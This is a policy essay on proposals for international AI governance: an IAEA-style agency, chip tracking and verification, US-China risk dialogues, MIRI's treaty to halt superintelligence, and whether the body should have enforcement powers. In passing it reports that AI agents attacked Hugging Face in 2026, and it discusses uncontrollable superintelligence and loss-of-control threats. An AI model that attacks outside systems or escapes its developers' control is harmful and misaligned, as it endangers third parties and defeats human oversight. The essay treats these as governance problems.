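The idea of pairing rules with an independent checker predates these proposals. In 2025 the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on things that AI must never do. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, they wanted a clear list of prohibitions, verification that others could audit, and an independent body set up by the parties to oversee both. They left the details to governments. A ban is simpler to inspect than a threshold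 if everyone agrees what it covers, but that agreement is hard to reach. The Stubb and Støre signatories proposed no prohibitions in 2026.

### How the IAEA works

Støre compared his proposed institution to the IAEA, as the Pope and the UN Secretary-General had done in 2023, when the idea of an "IAEA for AI" first became popular. The agency dates from 1957, but since 1970 most of its inspection work has been based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. These checks follow a set sequence.

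A state begins by declaring what nuclear material it has, where it keeps the material and how its facilities are designed. It then keeps accounts of the material and reports changes. Inspectors visit the declared sites to check the accounts against what is there. They count and weigh items, take samples, and examine the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. The agency bases its inspection goals on the "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material to make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. States that have accepted an Additional Protocol provide more information and let inspectors visit places where they have declared no material, which helps the agency look for secret programmes.

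Inspectors report suspected breaches to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board, a group of 35 member states, decides whether the state has broken its obligations. If it finds non-compliance, the agency's Statute requires it to call on the state to correct the breach and to report the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can suspend assistance or a member's privileges. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The agency's design does not guarantee that the Council will act on a referral, so whether it does has to be judged from the agency's record with rule-breakers.

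In this sequence, technicians establish the facts and governments then judge them. An accused state can still dispute the judgement, but it has to contend with measurements that inspectors made by methods it accepted in advance. This could be valuable for AI, because governments would otherwise argue at the same time about what had happened and what to do about it.

Supporters of inspecting rivals should be careful about how much of the IAEA they copy. The NPT exempts the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, from the full checks it requires of everyone else. These five states choose which civilian facilities to open to inspectors. The United States and China would have the strongest claim to the same treatment in an AI agency, and if they received it, inspectors would miss the places that matter most. The Organisation for the Prohibition of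 Chemical Weapons, which Belfield mentions only as an example of rigorous inspection, is a better model in this respect because its treaty imposes the same obligations on all parties, including the great powers.

### Belfield's agency and his chip agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, divides the work between two institutions. One, an International AI Agency, would develop safety standards, monitor whether members met them, and promote research and access to AI. This combination follows the IAEA, whose Statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy as well as guard against military use. Promotion would give countries without frontier laboratories a reason to join, but it would also make inspection harder, because an agency that helped members build computing capacity would add to the sites it had to watch.

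The agency's checks would build on national rules. Belfield wants governments to require companies to report frontier training runs in advance, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Over time these duties could grow into advance approval of the largest runs. The agency would then check whether companies and governments had done what they promised. For example, it would check whether a company had published its promised safety policy, met any cybersecurity level the policy required, and notified the national authority before releasing a system. Much of this is desk work, and Belfield would start with that. He would add remote monitoring later, and eventually send auditors to data centres to check, among other things, that nobody had tampered with monitoring features on the chips.

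He contrasts this with the International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Belfield's body would inspect particular firms and facilities. He considers the difference one of degree, but it matters between rivals. Certifying a jurisdiction means relying on its regulator, and a government that wanted its laboratory to win could tell the regulator to ignore violations.

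The Secure Chips Agreement would be the equivalent of the NPT. A state could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. The agreement would therefore have to track who had the chips, while the agency examined what members did with them. Belfield would start with a registry that gave each advanced chip a unique identity, then trace chips as they changed hands and audit them at random, and later rely on features built into the hardware.

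Amodei also offers chips as the reward for joining, but he asks for more in return, including a rejection of AI-powered repression. Belfield's agreement requires a certified system of safety regulation, which China could in principle obtain without changing how it governs. China would then gain access to chips that American export controls now deny it. This gives the rival whose participation matters most a real incentive to join, though the incentive would weaken as China's own chip industry improved. Access to chips would be a much weaker incentive for the United States. American companies design the leading chips, and the American government could probably get them without a certificate, so its reason for accepting inspection would have to be the chance to inspect others.

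Belfield thought in 2024 that governments had already taken the first steps. One of these steps was US Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An agency that checks national rules has little to check in a country without them, so the international plan now depends on the United States first restoring some of its domestic rules.

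### Which inputs inspectors could count

Critics of the comparison with the IAEA object that AI is software, whereas uranium is a physical material that somebody has to mine and enrich. Belfield concedes that this may be true of a trained model, but argues that making one requires a lot of visible equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He thinks regulators could focus on five to ten companies. If growth continued, a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

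He is right about the equipment, but a developer also needs things that leave much less for an inspector to find.

| Input | Can inspectors count it? | How it compares with fissile material |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, if makers register them | They come from few makers, but the same chip serves harmless and forbidden work |
| Data centres and electricity | Yes, for the largest sites | Big sites are hard to hide, but a developer might spread a run over several smaller ones |
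| Computation used in a training run | Only with access to the site or its records | It leaves no material to weigh afterwards |
| Training data | Hardly | Copying it costs almost nothing |
| Algorithms and know-how | No | They travel with people and papers, and reduce the number of chips a developer needs |
| A trained model | Not once somebody has copied it | A thief can take it and leave the original in place |

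Uranium for a bomb differs physically from ordinary reactor fuel, so inspectors can detect a breach by testing a sample. A chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden system, so counting a country's chips gives only an upper limit on what it could train. To learn what the country is training, inspectors need to know how it uses the chips.

The dangerous quantity also changes. Twenty-five kilograms will matter as much in ten years as they do now, whereas better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation. Belfield describes governments that had converged on a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, but his possible run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹, two thousand times as many. If that run took 90 days, the same data centre could reach the earlier threshold in about 65 minutes. Governments plan to raise the threshold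 as systems grow, so that it covers only a few, but if they do so while algorithms improve, they may exempt smaller systems that have become dangerous.

Belfield acknowledges that his institutions depend on computing power continuing to drive progress. He would consider the case for them much weaker if scaling slowed, algorithms improved greatly, or developers learned to train large systems across scattered sites. He treats the training run like uranium enrichment, as the stage at which governments can still intervene. Theft is therefore a serious gap, because the thief takes a model that has already been trained. He cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which no company in 2024 met even the third level, the one likely to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. An agency that approved training runs without inspecting security could certify a system as safe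 shortly before someone outside the membership stole it.

Critics also object that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree on the danger from AI. Belfield expects evaluations of new models to supply the missing evidence. The events of 2026 partly support him, since recorded break-ins persuaded leaders of 20 countries to sign a common text. But the break-ins did not settle how serious the danger is, and A News reports that Norwegian AI researchers disagree about the risks and the pace of development.

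### The missing signatures

The call's most obvious weakness is that neither the United States nor China signed it. Even if the launch signatories set up an agency and gave it every power they could, its inspectors would have no right to enter either country's leading laboratories, and the signatories themselves have little to inspect.

Supporters reply that a body can start without every country. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, defended his signature by arguing that the risks cross borders, and said governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries. Belfield makes a similar point using the history of the IAEA. Its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and today 178 of the UN's 193 member states belong to it. He also notes that China had taken part in the AI summits at a high level and had committed to establishing a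 safety institute.

The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from the beginning, and both backed the NPT. France and China, the nuclear powers that stayed out of the treaty until 1992, were never the leaders. This history suggests that a body can widen its coverage over decades once the strongest rivals have agreed to support it, but it gives little reason to expect that those rivals will join a body built by smaller states.

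Supporters can also work with countries that are not on the list. Britain did not sign at launch, but in November it agreed with Norway to strengthen cooperation on testing and evaluation and to look for ways their initiatives could support each other in multilateral forums, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. That could bring Britain's considerable expertise into the project without its signature. The statement also provides for joint work on AI-enabled defence, so the two governments are pursuing both outward-facing and inward-facing cooperation.

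Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, cash.ch reports. He says the European Union and the American government could act now by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This is a strong alternative for American companies that sell in Europe, because it doesn't need Washington to sign anything. It is less useful against a Chinese laboratory with no European business or a government's own military programme, which are the cases where supporters want international inspectors.

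The United States and China may yet want such inspectors for their own reasons. The Straits Times reports that senior officials of the two countries met on 20 September, the day before the launch, and pledged further talks on AI safety. If those talks ever produced limits on training, each side would want to check the other's compliance, but neither would want the other's officials in its data centres. International inspectors could avoid that problem, as Duffield says IAEA inspectors do. States such as Singapore and Finland could begin training inspectors and testing methods before either power agreed to admit them.

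## The case for rivals uniting against a shared danger

States that distrust each other have sometimes fought on the same side because both feared a third party more. Some writers on AI think the United States and China could do something similar. Their common enemy would be a terrorist or criminal group that gets hold of a dangerous model, or an AI system that nobody controls, rather than a government. Neither power would gain if such an enemy succeeded, so both could join one body while still competing over almost everything else. Joining would not require China to change how it governs, whereas entering Amodei's coalition would.

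An international body's role depends heavily on which danger its members unite against. Two rival powers that want to keep AI away from terrorists can continue building it as long as they guard what they build, but if they fear the AI itself, they have to stop building it.

### Keeping AI from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat superpowers separately from what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect the United States and China to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Rogue actors are less predictable, so threats may not work on them, and the remaining option is to limit what they can get hold of.

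The plan begins by requiring companies that sell advanced chips to obtain a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check the chips against the records, and tamper-evident cameras could confirm between visits that the chips were still there. Software on a chip could estimate the chip's location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and disable the chip if it was in the wrong country.

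Companies would also guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against terrorists and disloyal employees. They would not have to keep out the spies of a rival superpower. That could take years, and American companies would lose many researchers, since Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues worry less about a rival stealing weights than about their publication, because nobody can recall a model that anyone can download. They suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Models that stay private would still need safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and identity checks on customers who want access to hazardous capabilities.

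China would take part for its own safety. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Washington has worked with both Moscow and Beijing on weapons of mass destruction for the same reason. Their main precedent is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical weapons material in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. They argue that if Washington treated advanced chips like fissile material, Beijing might do the same.

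The rivals do share an interest, but the proposed tools would restrict China as well as terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues' example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and reroutes them to China. Beijing would therefore be helping to run a tracking system that also enforces an embargo against it. The proposed ban on publishing weights would also fall mostly on Chinese companies, since most of them publish theirs. Nunn–Lugar is a weak precedent for cooperation between rivals because it was carried out after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

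Rivals would give up very little by joining an agreement against outside threats. Neither power would have to slow its AI development, and a government gains almost nothing by letting terrorists have its chips or models. Carelessness is a bigger problem than cheating, so members would mostly need to share warnings and security methods, and would have less use for penalties.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

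The two governments publicly adopted this reasoning in May 2026. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

The same article describes a wider compact that the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposed in July. It covers four dangers:

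- AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
- help with biological and chemical weapons
- mass manipulation
- autonomous systems that their operators can't predict or control

The compact would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations that also had capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Developers would test such systems before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, wants these thresholds used only to prevent the four dangers, not as a system of global regulation.

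Governments can agree on GCSP's list of dangers, which it presents as undisputed, without agreeing on who poses them. Only the biological and chemical item clearly concerns terrorists. The cyberattacks the article cites as evidence came from hostile states, and an autonomous system would most likely escape from a leading laboratory. The proposed remedies also apply to each country's own developers, so the compact would do more to regulate its members than to defend them from outsiders.

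The talks between Washington and Beijing moved in the same direction. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first round in September, and officials prepared the next one through the two countries' trade consultations, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on a Taiwanese news site. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as agreeing to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The quoted sentences, neither of which names an enemy, match almost word for word, except that the American version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese version uses "AI".

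In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Avoiding misunderstandings is sensible, but it means treating the other government as a possible source of danger. The incident channel would help the governments avoid misunderstandings. They could take their list of what to report from the Strategic Foresight Group's compact, which would count stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and significant losses of control among its critical incidents.

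Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major. Even so, this is the most specific promise from the talks. It concerns the two countries' own armed forces, and its usefulness does not depend on a threat from terrorists.

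Bessent spoke of China as a rival. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions three days before the summit. But Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" in his speech in Shenzhen. The officials had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

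These arrangements show that the rivals will talk about AI and make modest promises to each other. But most of what the rivals have agreed to is meant to stop them from harming each other by accident, so the arrangements are poor evidence that a common enemy brought them together.

### When the enemy is superintelligence

The more ambitious proposals concern an AI that nobody could control. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, compares such an AI to an alien invasion, a threat that might lead governments to set aside their feuds. She proposes a Global AI Treaty Organisation that would deal with catastrophic risks and leave out anything that divides its members, including human rights and the labour market. It would monitor the development of highly capable AI, set basic safety requirements and respond when a system misbehaved. Large technology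 companies would belong to it alongside states, though governments could veto the basic ethical standards.

Bayer thinks agreement would be easier because the danger is remote, which makes compromise seem like a small sacrifice. This fits oddly with her invasion analogy, because invasions unite people by being urgent. A distant danger may get governments to sign an agreement, but it gives them little reason to keep making the sacrifices it requires. Those sacrifices have also grown since she wrote, because an organisation that oversaw the development of highly capable AI would now be examining the main projects of some of the world's most valuable companies.

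The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, argues from urgency instead. Four members of its Technical Governance Team drafted a full treaty, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains and defends it. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that building one too early could cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers had learned how to make it safe, which might take decades.

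The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other countries would join over time in return for security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions if necessary.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Using existing AI models | Allowed, on monitored chips where the site is large |
| Training with less than 10²² floating-point operations | Allowed without approval |
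| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 advanced chips (measured in Nvidia H100s) together outside a monitored site | Banned |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify | Banned |

The MIRI treaty's ceiling is very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. Amodei's proposed testing rules begin at ten times the ceiling, and the Strategic Foresight Group's at a hundred times or more. Those thresholds only trigger scrutiny, whereas Scher and colleagues would ban any training above theirs. They set it low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system.

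The research ban is meant to stop better algorithms from weakening the limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a developer using the most computation allowed could train a system that would take 243 times as much today. Eventually, members would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no way to make a halt last without it.

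They also explain why a smaller group wouldn't be enough. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On this view, a group of like-minded democracies can delay superintelligence, but only an agreement that includes the leading rivals and extends to everybody else can prevent it.

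The treaty would have considerable drawbacks, many of which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues say that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such a treaty. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, and the 2026 dialogue might count as a first step of that kind.

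### The comparison with wartime alliances

MIRI's team usually compares its treaty to arms control, but thinks the comparison doesn't explain why governments would accept a plan that demands so much of them. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) suggests another model, the military coalition that rivals form to defeat an urgent outside threat. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan, and Britain and the United States joined the Soviet Union against Germany. More recently, the United States and Iran both fought Islamic State in Iraq.

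The Second World War is a counterexample to the common objection that rivals will never cooperate on something expensive. At its peak, the war cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual output, and MIRI expects a halt to AI progress to cost far less. The essay also distinguishes wartime coalitions from alliances such as NATO, which exist to deter an attack. Some companies and governments will believe they can win a race to superintelligence whatever the risk. If threats can't discourage them, the coalition has to make the attempt impossible.

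Most of the developers who could build superintelligence work in the United States and China, the two countries that would lead the coalition, so its members would have to stop their own companies from building it. Britain and the Soviet Union, by contrast, fought a German army that neither had built, and they could not have ended the war by inspecting each other's factories.

Their defence would therefore consist largely of rules they impose on themselves. The training ceiling, the research ban and the limit on unmonitored chips would still have a purpose if there were no non-members, so they face inward. They are also operative rules in Duffield's sense, because members would have to follow them every day. Scher and colleagues name two kinds of actor that could defeat the treaty, countries outside it and members with secret state-backed projects, and a key aim of theirs is to assure each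 member that the others are not cheating. Only the chip embargo and the other measures against non-members resemble defence in the ordinary sense.

MIRI distinguishes its plan from the earlier *Superintelligence Strategy*, which aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. MIRI's plan would stop anyone from developing it, including superpowers and international corporations. Members might accept the rules because they see a common enemy, but the rules would still bind the members themselves.

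### A model of rivals as allies

In 2019, Niou and Zeigler showed mathematically in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* that distrust between allies can strengthen an alliance.

Their model has three players, each with a share of the world's resources, and two of them ally against the third. Each player decides how much to spend on fighting and keeps the rest as wealth. A side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending on fighting, so if the allies spend *Q* and the outsider spends *q*, the allies win with probability *Q* / (*Q* + *q*). The winning side takes the loser's unspent wealth. If the allies win, they divide it in proportion to what each spent on fighting.

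The model represents rivalry as *v*, the probability that the alliance breaks down and everyone fights everyone. If *v* is zero, each ally is tempted to leave defence spending to the other. As *v* rises, each also has to arm against its partner, which also strengthens the alliance against the outsider. If the outsider's share of resources is *w*, the spending formulas give the alliance a winning probability of (1 + *K*) / 3, where *K* = *w* + *v*(1 − *w*). With three equal players, the allies win 44 per cent of the time if they trust each other completely, and 56 per cent if they think the alliance is as likely to break down as to hold.

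Niou and Zeigler call this the alliance paradox. They also find that some rivalry can leave the allies better off, despite the extra spending and the risk of collapse. For three equal players, this holds for any *v* between zero and one half. By their formulas, the benefit peaks at only about 1 per cent, when *v* is one quarter.

The burden can fall more heavily on the weaker ally. In one of Niou and Zeigler's examples, one ally has 46 per cent of all resources, the other has 29 per cent, and the alliance has an even chance of breaking down. The stronger ally then spends 35 per cent of its resources on fighting, and the weaker spends about 45 per cent. A small state therefore takes a particular risk when it joins a much stronger rival. Niou and Zeigler conclude that it is generally better to join a stronger power only if it is a friend, and to side with an enemy only against someone stronger.

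This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that the United States and China could cooperate without trusting each other, but the main result depends on the same weapons working against both the outsider and the partner. In MIRI's coalition, members contribute by holding back. A government that expected the treaty to collapse would prepare by hiding chips, keeping a research team together or secretly training its own system, and each of these would bring superintelligence closer. More distrust would therefore weaken the coalition, the reverse of the paradox.

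The paradox also fails for a coalition against terrorists, with milder consequences. A chip register does not protect the United States from China's own AI, so fear of China gives Washington no extra reason to maintain one.

Other assumptions also fit superintelligence badly. The outsider in the model exists from the start and has its own resources, whereas a superintelligence would have none until somebody built it. The model adds the allies' efforts together, so a strong ally can make up for a lazy one, but a single successful secret project would defeat a halt however carefully everyone else behaved. The model also rules out a deal between an ally and the outsider after the alliance breaks down. A government that decided to build superintelligence would be hoping for such a deal, because it would expect the system to serve its interests.

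Niou and Zeigler's finding that alliances between rivals gain strength but lose stability carries over more easily. They cite Zeigler's earlier research on civil wars, which found that about 75 per cent of rebel alliances joined groups that had fought each other before or were ideologically opposed, and that these alliances were significant predictors of a return to war.

### Whether the threat is clear, external and lasting

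In its essay, MIRI admits that a critic could say the threat of superintelligence is not clear, external or even defeatable. MIRI replies that the threat will become clearer with time, and hopes this will happen soon enough for governments to act. That is plausible, and the attack on Hugging Face has already changed some minds, including Amodei's. Trump has heard the same warnings, but he told the Shenzhen summit that the technology was "almost completely good", while adding that it needed watching.

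Waiting for clarity also conflicts with MIRI's own plan. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, so governments must halt development before anyone trains one. But the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in 1939 and fought beside Britain only after Germany invaded it in 1941. If the United States and China also waited until they were under attack, a treaty would come too late. The best hope is probably a series of smaller accidents that frighten both governments without causing a catastrophe.

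To the objection that the threat isn't external, MIRI replies that one can easily imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign power. This may help people picture the danger, but Britain in 1941 already knew that the German army was an enemy, whereas the data centre would probably stand in a member country and belong to a company that the government was proud of. Until something went wrong, its owners would call it an asset, and the member might well agree.

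The essay barely addresses whether the enemy can be defeated, beyond suggesting that this is imaginable. The draft treaty has a better approach, preventing the enemy from existing. Success would be harder to recognise, though, because if the halt worked, no superintelligence would appear and some members would start to ask whether the danger had ever been real.

As MIRI concedes, coalitions last only as long as the threat they face. By the essay's dates, the longest of its seven historical examples, the Chinese united front against Japan, lasted ten years, and the other six lasted six years or less. The treaty might have to last for decades, with no battles to remind members why they joined.

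MIRI argues that the limited life of coalitions can be an advantage. Members of wartime coalitions often plan for the peace while they are still fighting, as the Allies did when they designed the post-war financial system at Bretton Woods. A halt would similarly give governments time to study the problems of superintelligence and prepare for the day they lifted it. The danger would last until someone knew how to control such a system, so members would have a reason to stay if they still believed the danger was real.

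The hardest moment might come once researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. The shared danger would be gone, and each power would have a strong reason to build it before the other. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only after creating a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The former allies would then still have to watch one another because of their rivalry.

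## The case for a body without powers of enforcement

Some officials, companies and scholars want an international body that would demand much less of governments than defending allies, admitting inspectors or halting development. It would share knowledge about dangerous systems, write standards for testing them, or help poorer countries use AI, and national governments would decide whether to make anyone comply. Testing standards would still concern what members do at home, but a body that only widened access to AI would neither defend its members nor police them.

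### Why leave enforcement to national governments

Supporters of a body without enforcement powers say that AI changes faster than governments can negotiate. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. If that continued through five years of treaty talks, the agents' capacity would grow to between about 380 and 33,000 times its starting level, and any test the negotiators had begun with would be obsolete. A standards body can publish a new test as soon as its experts agree on one, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it.

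That is a good reason to keep technical details out of the main text of a treaty, but it doesn't follow that the treaty should have no penalties. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds every party. An AI treaty could similarly set the duty to test and the penalty for not testing, and let experts rewrite the tests.

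Governments also resist outside control over their companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly states that it does not create mandatory licences or permits. A government that won't make its companies seek permission from its own officials is unlikely to make them admit foreign officials. Japan is reluctant too. After the Paris meeting on AI safety in November, its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews (2026) reports. These attitudes could change if the United States and China agreed on limits and each came to fear the other's cheating more than inspections, but a body that needs governments' consent now has to work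 with their current attitudes.

The most practical argument for a weak body is that it can start work while negotiators are still arguing about a strong one. It can collect incident reports and compare test methods, and its members can give it more powers later. Finance has some encouraging precedents. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore the standards now risk being blacklisted. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them.

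Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, uses both examples to argue the opposite in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). He says that breaking these standards has real consequences, and that without such consequences an AI standard would be only a suggestion. He is right about the consequences, but neither body can fine a bank or close it. National regulators and the financial markets impose the penalties, so an international body can work without powers of enforcement as long as somebody else has them and uses them.

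### Why states break agreements

Two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, supplied much of the theory behind this view in their article *On Compliance* (1993) and their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they have usually shaped the text to suit their interests and because officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to reconsider it every time. They thought deliberate cheating was rare. They attributed most breaches to unclear rules or to governments lacking the money, skills or control over private firms to carry them out, and some to the time that change takes.

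If that is right, punishment is mostly a waste of effort. Sanctions are expensive for the countries that impose them, and they don't clarify vague rules or train anyone. Chayes and Chayes preferred reporting, technical help, procedures for settling what a rule means, and steady pressure on governments to explain themselves.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They agreed that compliance was generally high and enforcement rare, but argued that this was because states mostly choose to sign treaties that require only modest departures from what they would have done anyway. They called the size of that departure the depth of cooperation. A deeper agreement brings larger benefits, but states also gain more by cheating on it, so it needs stronger penalties, at least large enough to cancel that gain.

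Suppose a country's laboratories already spend six weeks testing each new model, and breaking the rules would bring embarrassment and some lost cooperation, which together would offset the benefit of about a four-week lead. The country will comply with a rule requiring eight weeks of testing, because cheating would gain it only two weeks, but it will break a rule requiring 26 weeks, because cheating would gain it 20. An observer who saw only the eight-week rule would report perfect compliance without any serious penalty, and might wrongly conclude that a 26-week rule would work too.

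The dispute is easier to judge with particular breaches in mind. The members of an AI body might, for example, adopt a testing rule. Before a company deploys a frontier model, an independent evaluator must test it for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and the company's government must send the results to the other members.

A member can appear to break a rule because the rule is unclear. Suppose an evaluator tests a company's model in March and finds nothing alarming. In May the company gives the model tools for running programs on other computers and sells it as an agent. Its government sends no new results because it takes "model" to mean the trained weights, which haven't changed. Another member thinks the company is selling an untested system. A penalty would seem unfair to the first government and would leave the next one just as confused, whereas a technical committee could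 rule that adding such tools requires a new test.

A country may break the rules because it lacks the capacity to follow them. A smaller country might have one frontier laboratory and a regulator with a handful of staff, none of whom can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. If the laboratory has a customer waiting, the regulator might let it release the model with only the cyber tests done. A fine would leave the regulator with less money to hire a biologist. Borrowed experts would solve the problem. Libnanews reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute at the Paris meeting.

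A government might break a rule deliberately. For example, an evaluator might find that a model can break into the control systems of power stations. Fixing this would take three months, and a foreign rival will release a similar model in three weeks. The government tells the evaluator to leave out that test and reports that the model passed the others. Everybody understood the rule and had the means to follow it, so clearer wording and free training would not prevent the breach. The government will comply only if it expects to lose more from breaking the rule than from the delay.

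All three governments have sent incomplete results, and other countries may find it hard to tell them apart. A body without enforcement powers can still help by offering to rule on the disputed word or to send borrowed experts. The first two governments have good reason to accept. The third would have to invent a reason to refuse, and would have fewer excuses once the rule was clear. If it refused anyway, the body could only publicise the refusal.

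The AI accidents of 2026 mostly support Chayes and Chayes. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and better containment would do more than a fine to prevent a repeat. But no international rule constrained anyone when those accidents happened. A rule that delayed the leading laboratories by months would create the temptation to cheat that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe, especially for the two leading countries.

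Their argument still allows for a body that cannot punish. Their example is trade, where other states can punish a cheat by raising their own tariffs, without a central authority to order it. In an AI agreement, the prospect that other members would resume their own development if inspectors exposed cheating could similarly deter it. Even supporters of a weak body may therefore want it to carry out verification.

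### The Paris declaration

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, most of them by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies, and four research and advocacy groups. The Dutch government's list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury secretary Bessent took part.

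The declaration's commitments vary in how much they require. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to support outside testing, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already admits evaluators on its own terms can continue as before. Other promises would require more change. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers must also be able to shut down the systems they control, even during training and internal use, when some of the worst accidents of 2026 happened.

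Governments also agree to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they recognise that their laws need to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and warning one another quickly. But they go only as far as "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and have not yet agreed to set up a body.

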